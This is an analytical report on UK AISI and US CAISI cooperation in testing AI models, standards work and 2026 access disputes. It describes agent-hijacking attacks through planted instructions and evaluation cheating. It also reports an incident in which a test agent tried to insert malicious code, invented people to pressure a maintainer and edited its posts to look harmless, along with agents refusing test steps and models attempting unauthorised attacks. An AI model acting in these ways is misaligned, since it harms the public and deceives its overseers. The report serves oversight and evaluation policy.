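| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Jailbreak defences | Jailbreak defences | Yes | Same safeguard; how closely they worked is unclear | Anthropic |
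| May–August 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Security against hijacking | Biological safeguards | Yes, but CAISI attacked the released product | Parallel | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | 13 models in a public contest | Methods of analysis | Co-authors; exact role unclear | Not clear | Joint research | Gray Swan, with both institutes and several companies |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber and biology | Cyber and safeguards | Yes | Parallel | OpenAI; AISI also published its cyber results |
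| April–July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Broad assessments | Cyber | No sign of it | Parallel | Each institute separately |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber | Cyber | No, but before the weights came out | Joint | Both institutes |

### CAISI's work on Chinese models

CAISI evaluated most Chinese models alone, starting in autumn 2025 with several from DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that these models trailed American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and treated censorship as a possible risk to users. CAISI found that attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models more easily than those built on leading American ones, and make the hijacked agents send phishing emails or steal passwords.

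The next model was Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released that November. NIST described it as the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, in July. By the end of the year, NIST had also added an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

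Some of the work goes well beyond testing. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 gives the date of Z.ai's stock market listing, the company's value at the time, and its plans to raise more money. That is useful to a government tracking its competitors, but a British evaluator would have little reason to collect it. CAISI kept the job of assessing "adversary" systems under its newest name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

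AISI separately tested two of the same models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which provides a rough check on CAISI's results. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. AISI found that both models performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because AISI measured only cyber abilities and CAISI used a wider set of tests. But both institutes found that the Chinese models were behind. Their agreement is reassuring because CAISI has instructions to promote American AI, and a sceptic might wonder whether these influenced its unflattering results for Chinese models. A separate British test guards against that better than a joint report whose wording both institutes agreed on.

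The two institutes also duplicated a lot of effort. AISI published its comparison in the same month as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. AISI wrote that it was already planning to give Kimi K3 the same tests once the weights came out, and within days it published on that model jointly with CAISI.

### The turn to security

Since the renamings, all the known tests that the two institutes have run together or side by side have concerned cyberattacks, biological misuse, jailbreaks or the hijacking of agents. None of them covered how well models can develop software and other AI systems, which the institutes had also tested in 2024. That ability matters for loss of control because a model that is good at AI research might speed up the development of systems that people can't oversee.

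AISI continued this kind of work alone. Besides the alignment tests on Claude, it published research in April 2026 on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in September it reported how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

The purpose of the security testing also changed. The 2024 reports mostly covered what a model could do. In 2025 the institutes spent much more of their time testing whether a company's defences worked, and helped repair them when they didn't. This is arguably more valuable to the public, because fixing a flaw that lets a stranger take over someone's accounts makes people safer, unlike knowing how a model scores on a set of hacking challenges.

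### Who tells the public?

Most of what is known about the two institutes' work on American models now comes from the developers, though AISI has published its own results for several of these models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI has published long assessments of Chinese models, but its list of publications includes no full evaluation of an American model since the joint report on o1. Its reports on Chinese models include some results for American models for comparison.

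This makes outside scrutiny harder. The 2024 reports showed how many tasks each institute used, how it scored them and which older models it used for comparison, so readers could judge the quality of the tests. In September 2025, readers instead got a selection of examples from the companies whose products had failed. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for describing serious failures, but both naturally wrote mostly about problems they had fixed, so readers can't tell how many weaknesses remain.

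Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on how testers got past a safeguard would be very useful to criminals. But the GPT-5.5 system card gives AISI's success rates, its margins of error and the limits of its tests without revealing how to attack a network. CAISI could have released the same sort of information about its own tests.

Not all results were public before the renamings either. AISI's biology findings, for example, were missing in 2024. In December 2025 AISI acknowledged that it had "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies" up to then. Since the renamings, the public has lost the occasional report on an American model that both governments were prepared to sign.

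### Did the cooperation deepen or shrink?

The companies' accounts provide good evidence for the view that the cooperation became deeper and less visible. Testers had months of access instead of a short period before a launch, saw internal documents and prototypes, and could watch the companies act on their findings. OpenAI argued that continuing work of this kind can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations", and the repairs to ChatGPT Agent support that.

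But nearly all of this evidence is about each institute's relationship with a company, which can become much closer without bringing the two institutes any closer together. The weekly meetings were between AISI and OpenAI, and CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent for its own purposes.

The Kimi K3 report and the hijacking paper both required the institutes to work together, which is evidence against the view that joint testing shrank to parallel work. GPT-5.5 is the best example for that view, but the institutes mostly ran separate tests in 2024 too.

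Each institute probably deepened its work with developers and kept working with the other at about the same level, but less regularly and mostly without joint reports. The loss is greatest for American frontier models, which were the only subject of the 2024 joint reports and are still the most capable.

Joint testing was hard to resume in the second half of 2026. In August AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of its testing could resume. By then American developers were holding new models back from AISI at the White House's request.

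It is unclear whether the institutes saw each other's results on GPT-5.5 before its release. If CAISI's experts knew that the model had completed AISI's range when they called its improvement marginal, the institutes were still sharing results, which is the most important part of working together. If the experts found out from OpenAI's system card, they knew no more about the British tests than the public did.

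## Has the shared work moved from testing to standards?

The shared work has partly moved to standards. In 2026 both institutes worked on common methods for testing AI models, and in July the International Network published its first guidance on the subject. But AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 the same month, so joint testing has continued alongside the work on methods. The two institutes don't appear to have issued any standard or guidance by themselves.

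A test is a way to find out something about one model, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network. A standard is an agreed rule for how to run such a test, including how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use. Standards organisations set formal standards, usually after long negotiations. Governments and researchers also publish guidance, or "best practice", which is quicker to write and easier to ignore. Almost everything CAISI and AISI have published about methods is guidance.

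### Why two correct tests can disagree

In January 2025, when CAISI was still US AISI, its staff used planted instructions to try to hijack agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built by researchers at ETH Zurich. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate of five such attacks rose from 57% when the staff tried each one once to 80% when they tried each one 25 times.

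Both figures are correct, since 57% is the success rate for an attacker who gets one try and 80% is the rate for an attacker who gets 25. If one team had published the first figure and another team the second, readers might have thought that the teams had tested different models or that one team had better hackers. Readers also couldn't have calculated one figure from the other. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always succeed. The agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time, which only the people who ran the test could have known.

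The choice of attack made an even bigger difference. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks worked 11% of the time. American and British testers then designed new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others. The best of these worked 81% of the time. A team that used only the standard attacks would have thought the agent fairly secure.

CAISI later found a mismatch of this kind in its own work. It had been running SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, with internet access, which might let a model look up the answer, while other evaluators had been running it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that staff noticed only when they read transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setting. CAISI moved its coding tests offline and urged benchmark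 developers to publish clear rules. In May 2026 CAISI still warned that its scores on this benchmark tended to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of different prompts, agent software and limits on how much text a model could process.

### What CAISI has published

This problem suits an institute inside NIST, because measurement and standards are the agency's main business and Lutnick had told CAISI to help industry develop voluntary standards. Other evaluators can also reuse the same guidance, whereas every new test takes staff time and a willing developer. That probably matters a lot for an institute with CAISI's budget.

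CAISI's main contribution is NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and report the results. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* credits CAISI's experience with leading American AI organisations and research at NIST and elsewhere, but doesn't mention AISI. It is unclear whether NIST has finished the guide, but the International Network was still citing the draft in July.

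By late March CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory had also published a report on statistical models for evaluations, and NIST had promised guidelines on the security of AI agents. In August NIST asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2, a broader framework for testing AI.

CAISI's work on agents goes beyond testing. In February 2026 it launched an initiative to help agents work securely for their users and with other companies' systems. An agent that books a flight, for example, may have to prove to the airline whom it is acting for. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST named other American agencies as partners but no foreign institute. These standards would affect how companies build their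 products, so much more money is at stake than in a common way to count attempts.

CAISI doesn't control every step from guidance to a formal standard. The Information Technology Laboratory is writing "zero drafts", early texts that it hopes to submit to standards organisations. As of March 2026, it had released only outlines of two, one on testing AI and the other on documenting data and models.

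### British software in American tests

UK AISI's biggest contribution to common methods is its testing software, Inspect, which it made freely available in May 2024. According to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the accompanying library has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and the main software has more than 240 contributors. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial.

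CAISI also uses Inspect, which is British software. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) calls it the framework "that CAISI uses to run evaluations". When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 to help measure how far China lagged, it used the agent program that comes with Inspect for the tasks that needed an agent.

Some work has gone in the other direction. US AISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo, added attacks such as automated phishing, adapted it to run on Inspect, and released the code. The Inspect library now includes AgentDojo, and the entry, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, attributes US AISI's extension to a joint exercise with the UK's AISI.

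A newer program, Inspect Scout, is better evidence of cooperation than CAISI's use of freely available software. AISI built it with the company Meridian Labs to search test logs for problems, and CAISI helped the developers decide on its features, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

Shared software removes some accidental differences between tests, but evaluators still have to choose the settings. CAISI said that for the simulated network attack in the Kimi K3 assessment, the two institutes reported results under a single limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This limit is a tiny shared standard that covers only one test.

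### The nearest thing to joint guidance

In April 2026, staff from both institutes published *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a case where an agent performed unexpectedly poorly on 40 hacking challenges, each run ten times. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that the agent had refused to take key steps, often on the grounds that they were "too dangerous". A search for words like "sorry" missed many of these refusals, so the researchers built a better scanner.

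CAISI fairly describes this as a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators, but 12 of its 20 authors worked at AISI and only one at CAISI. The rest came from universities, companies and research groups. The paper is a set of suggestions from researchers, and neither government has adopted it as official guidance.

NIST's March presentation also suggests that the institutes were working on methods together. It listed AISI among the organisations with which CAISI had memoranda of understanding. One use it gave for these agreements was sharing results confidentially to improve safeguards and develop evaluation methods. The list also includes AI companies, so some uses may not apply to AISI. Still, the list is the clearest American confirmation that a memorandum with AISI remained in place.

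### How the Network dropped "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

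The public accounts don't identify which member asked to drop "safety" from the Network's name. The US is an obvious candidate, because it had removed the word from its own institute's name six months earlier and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. But Britain had dropped the word before the US did, and it was the Network's coordinator by the end of the meeting. Canada and Singapore still call their institutes AI safety institutes, so at least some members still accepted the word.

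The two countries describe their roles in the Network differently. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had "helped launch" it. The US agency NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI had founded the Network and that the members' early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. Britain's role as coordinator included turning that consensus into detailed guidance.

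The members published their points of agreement in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight, including that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. CAISI hasn't published enough about its work on American models, including GPT-5.5, to meet this standard, and AISI also keeps many results private. The members left open what evaluators should share when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

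### What the Network recommends

The Network (NAAIMES) released its first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI models made by others.

It sensibly advises evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but lets them vary the prompt when they want to find out the most each model can do. A prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is.

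The members also recommend dividing a test's tasks into three groups. Evaluators would use two to five tasks to try out the model, 70–80% to improve the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Otherwise they risk tuning the model to the questions they score it on and inflating its score. The members called this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in measuring what a model can do.

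The table shows where the Network sends readers for more detail on some of its recommendations.

| Recommendation | Where the Network points readers |
|---|---|
| Design tests to be comparable, realistic and affordable | NIST's draft AI 800-2 |
| Keep the tasks for the final score separate | AISI's method for getting the best performance from a model |
| Keep full logs and read transcripts | The paper by staff at AISI, CAISI and elsewhere |
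| Look for models that cheat | CAISI's research on cheating |
| Run a small trial first to limit costs | Singapore's testing guide |

The document therefore combines American and British methods more fully than anything the two institutes have issued themselves. But two teams following it could still report different scores for the hijacking attacks, such as 57% and 80%. The members warn that the number of attempts affects the result, but they don't set a number. They do ask evaluators to record how they calculated the result, so readers would be able to see why the scores differ.

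The guidance's scope is also narrow. The members left out tests of safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people do harm, and tests of agents, though they noted that many of the same practices apply to agent tests. Most of what AISI and CAISI have tested together since the renamings falls under these exclusions. The guidance would be more useful for testing a model on a set of biology questions than for testing ChatGPT Agent.

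### Can CAISI share methods and still pursue dominance?

The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, and NIST has said that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. These goals have so far caused little conflict in a partnership based on shared methods, although they sound incompatible with it. One way to dominate a standard is to write the draft that others start from. CAISI published its draft in January, and by July a British-coordinated group had built international guidance on it. An American official could reasonably call that a success, and it did not disadvantage British evaluators.

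Britain has ambitions too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Inspect could become the industry standard and give British firms "a distinct advantage", since they would have staff trained on it and could work with the people improving it. This competition is milder because American firms can use and change Inspect for free.

Regulation could cause more trouble. The European Union belongs to the Network, and the best-practice document notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If European regulators used the Network's methods to judge whether companies had complied, CAISI would have helped support the kind of foreign regulation it has been instructed to resist. American companies might still prefer a single method that the US government helped write to several it had no part in.

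The conflict is most likely to become acute over agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network's members plan to concentrate on them next. CAISI plans its own guidelines on agent security, and the stated aim of its standards initiative is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The Network's third joint test has already covered agents. UK AISI named participants in the test from every member except the US, for reasons that are unclear. If the Network bases its guidance on that test, CAISI will have to decide whether to accept methods it may have had little part in developing.

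## Why did Washington hold new models back from British testers in 2026?

American officials said they wanted to test new models themselves and secure US systems before foreign partners received the models. This was probably the main reason, though it fits some of the models better than others, and the officials seem to have overstated how long they had followed this practice. The request to hold the models back came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. There are no reports that CAISI was involved. A British minister lobbied against the request, and the White House dropped it within weeks.

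### Washington starts choosing who gets access

The dispute grew out of AI models' skill at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The White House opposed the company's plan to add another 70, partly on national security grounds. AISI tested Mythos Preview that spring, apparently without objection from Washington.

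In June the US government went much further by imposing export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls normally stop companies from sending goods such as weapons or advanced chips abroad, but when applied to an AI model, they can make it illegal to let a foreigner use the model. Kelly (2026) described the effect as "essentially banning foreign users" in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic pulled both models, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The controls were temporary, and by late July AISI was testing Mythos 5.

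About two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

In July the broadcaster CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest American models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Its report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, added that the two companies needed government approval for their lists of early partners. A White House official quoted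 in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* disagreed, saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

Anthropic had just had to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion, even if the official was right about the law. By the summer, AISI needed the companies' consent to test new models and, in practice, the US government's as well.

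### How the American review worked

In early June, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary review of new models' cyber abilities. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. The order ruled out turning the review into a licensing system.

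The first step was to develop classified tests. The law firm Alston & Bird explained that this job went to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They would also set the capability threshold above which a model needed special treatment. The NSA's director would then decide whether a particular model was above it, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others.

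If the model was above the threshold, the developer could let the US government examine it before giving it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. A&O Shearman, another law firm, pointed out that the order has no criteria for choosing them. Nothing guaranteed AISI a place, though an allied government's testing institute might seem an obvious candidate. Even if chosen, AISI would get the model after the US government did.

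CAISI had a minor part in this and didn't decide which models needed review or who could have them afterwards. The director of NIST was among the officials to be consulted about the classified tests, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that reviewers might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. CAISI's renegotiated testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were also still in place in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

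CAISI also lost some control over its own work. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

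In July, CAISI still published reports on two Chinese models, its own assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3. The pause may have ended by then, or officials may have objected only to reports about American models. The pause can't be why CAISI and AISI first stopped publishing joint reports on American models, because the last one came out in December 2024, but it did make another one less likely.

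The White House finished the detailed framework for the review in August but decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) warned that US allies would be "left guessing". The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review covered only closed models, which their developers tightly control. Most of the models that AISI needed a company's help to test were closed.

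### The weeks without early access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, although similar American organisations had received access. The Financial Times was the first to report this, and Kelly wrote on 9 September that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations.

Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with more restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the restrictions would have hidden much of what it wanted to measure, and any weaknesses it found would already have been in a product on sale. Ticong (2026) made a similar point in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* about losing the period before launch when a developer can still change its safeguards.

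AISI also lost the chance to check some of Anthropic's own results in advance. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company warned that these figures don't predict real-world behaviour.

The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more American and international partners. This suggests that AISI's access to the model depended partly on Washington's approval.

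On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, met at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later Politico reported that ONCD had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Neither company would comment. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute didn't have access to Anthropic's model.

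It is unclear when ONCD first made the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that a White House instruction in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched that model on 1 September, so either the request was older than the reports about it, or Anthropic first held back for some other reason. Cavanaugh and Camilleri said the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the reports of the request and of its reversal. If the interruption is counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, AISI went without early access for about 40 days.

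AISI had lost early access to new American models but could still do useful work on released ones. On 28 September it published its simulations of GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use and attempted unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary, AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. A Reuters story in the Straits Times described the change more cautiously, as allowing American developers to share models with Britain without getting into trouble with the administration, which leaves the decision with the companies.

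Anthropic shared a pre-release version of its next Mythos model, Claude Mythos 5.2, with AISI before launching the model in November. AISI tested it and discussed the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December. This is much better evidence that access had returned than the October newspaper reports. It is the only clear case of such testing since the reversal, though AISI often tests models without announcing it.

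The table sets out what the US government and AISI did with each of the main models.

| Model | US government's position | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | CAISI tested it before release | Yes |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Export controls, then access for selected US organisations | Probably; it was certainly testing the model in July |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | Asked OpenAI to limit it to approved partners | Not clear; it was testing a version in July |
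| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Anthropic was coordinating wider access with the government | No |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (September) | ONCD wanted US testing first | Apparently not |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Not clear | Yes |

### Do the official reasons hold up?

A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Limiting Mythos 5.1 to American organisations makes some sense given that aim. When a new model can find previously unknown flaws, the most dangerous period is between its first use and the repair of those flaws. Defenders need a head start, and every extra group with access makes a leak or theft a little more likely.

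The reason is less convincing for the 22 September models. Once a company has launched a model, attackers can use it too, so keeping it from a few British evaluators does little to protect anyone. The White House could still have worried about the special versions that AISI receives, which have some safeguards switched off. But American and British evaluators had both received such a version of GPT-5.5 before its release in April. Officials didn't publicly explain what, if anything, had changed by September to require the US to go first.

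British testers were also a fairly small part of the security problem. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies didn't have security "that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models". Irving may underestimate the risk of sharing models with AISI because he worked there. Still, if he was right about the companies' security, a hostile government could steal the models more easily from them than from AISI.

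The official also said that the US reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access. If Kelly was right that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model AISI had missed, AISI must have seen Mythos 5 before its release. Ticong noted that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected US organisations after a government review, and asked why Mythos 5.1 was different.

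At most, the official was describing a policy from that summer. The executive order was only three months old, and OpenAI's executives had said in late June that no voluntary framework existed yet, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The policy could still have stayed the same since then. American agencies may have gone first every time, with AISI getting the model later but still before launch, and in September the companies may have launched before AISI's turn came.

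The official's other reason was "because they're American companies". That reason doesn't depend on how dangerous a model is, and it would justify an American first look at every future model. It also fits a remark attributed to Trump. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, says he argued that "globalist" organisations shouldn't interfere in the development of American models. The remark is second-hand and may not have been about AISI, so it is weak evidence. Still, national control probably mattered to the White House as well as security.

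### Did AISI's accident play a part?

A security incident at AISI may have been another reason Washington held models back. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a cyber test had spent several days taking actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions, in 10 of the test's 122 runs.

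In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, which made it appear impossible to complete by the intended route. AISI also had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked. An American official who read this could reasonably wonder whether it was safe to send AISI a more capable model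 with its safeguards removed.

The dates fit the incident as an explanation fairly well. AISI stopped the related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. In August Anthropic acknowledged the incident, paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. AISI announced on 1 October that most of its testing could resume, and ten days later the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind.

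Even so, no source says that the incident caused the loss of access. Ticong described the two events side by side without claiming that one led to the other. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) mentioned concern about cyber risks after a series of incidents, but gave the security of US systems as the official reason for the request.

The incident explains Anthropic's decision better than it explains the White House's. By AISI's count, Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, so Anthropic had good reason to be careful with the next Mythos model. But ONCD's request also covered OpenAI, and the official justified it by the companies' nationality, without mentioning AISI's security.

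AISI's accident probably didn't produce the policy, though it may have made it harder for the institute's supporters in Washington to defend it. OpenAI described the accident together with one at Irregular, a private company that tests OpenAI's models, where a setup mistake let models reach the public internet. If careless testing had been the main worry, the White House should have been just as concerned about private evaluators, yet the reported request was about AISI.

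### Who could have prevented the interruption?

CAISI had more reason than any other American body to want AISI to keep its access. The two institutes had published their Kimi K3 report only two months before the request became public. But CAISI appears to have had no say. ONCD had been the companies' main contact on the review since before Trump signed the order, when it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and others on the plan (Schwartz and Palazzolo, *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*).

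The two institutes' staff hadn't fallen out, but good relations between them weren't enough to protect the joint testing. Even if CAISI's evaluators were completely willing to compare results on a new model with AISI's, another part of the US government could still make sure that AISI had no results to compare.

The governments' two memoranda did not protect AISI's access, and neither did its agreements with the companies. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, and there is no sign that OpenAI resisted. Both companies need the US government's goodwill far more than they need AISI's, so any company in their position would probably have done the same.

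The episode can be seen as a success for the partnership. The White House made a request that hurt Britain, Britain complained, and the White House gave way in less than three weeks. It did this even though the two governments disagreed about regulating AI and Britain had no legal way to force a change. The Straits Times story treated the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety.

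The test of Mythos 5.2 gives this argument some support. Britain clearly has influence in Washington on this subject, perhaps because AISI's tests are useful to the Americans too. But a minister had to lobby to restore an arrangement that had previously worked without lobbying, and neither government appears to have published the terms. AISI may now get models at the same time as American agencies, or only after they have finished. If it has to wait, a short American delay could use up most of the time before a launch, and AISI would lose its early access again without a formal refusal.

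### What Britain did next

On 12 October, the day after the reported reversal, Narayan was due to give a speech in London arguing that AI companies must improve their security and couldn't be left to regulate themselves. According to Butcher, he planned to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure. The government also planned to use frontier AI to defend its own departments against cyberattacks. Burnham had already promised at the United Nations to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards.

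These plans could put Britain at odds with Trump, who thinks American developers should largely regulate themselves. But they would do little to improve AISI's access, because none of the amendments Butcher described would require a company to hand over a model.

Since 2024, critics have pointed to AISI's lack of legal powers, and the events of September strengthened their case. Parliament could, for example, require developers to let AISI test a frontier model before they sell it in Britain. This would work well against a company that was merely reluctant, because Britain is a valuable market and testing would cost less than losing it.

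A legal condition on British sales would work much less well against the US government. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so Parliament would have had no British sale to attach a condition to. If Washington used export controls again, a developer selling in Britain could not obey both American and British law, and would almost certainly break the British law or leave the British market.

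Britain might get more from being named in writing as one of the "trusted partners" in the American review, with a date by which AISI would receive each model. The White House could probably agree to this without changing Trump's order. AISI would still depend on American consent, but its staff could plan joint tests with CAISI around that date.
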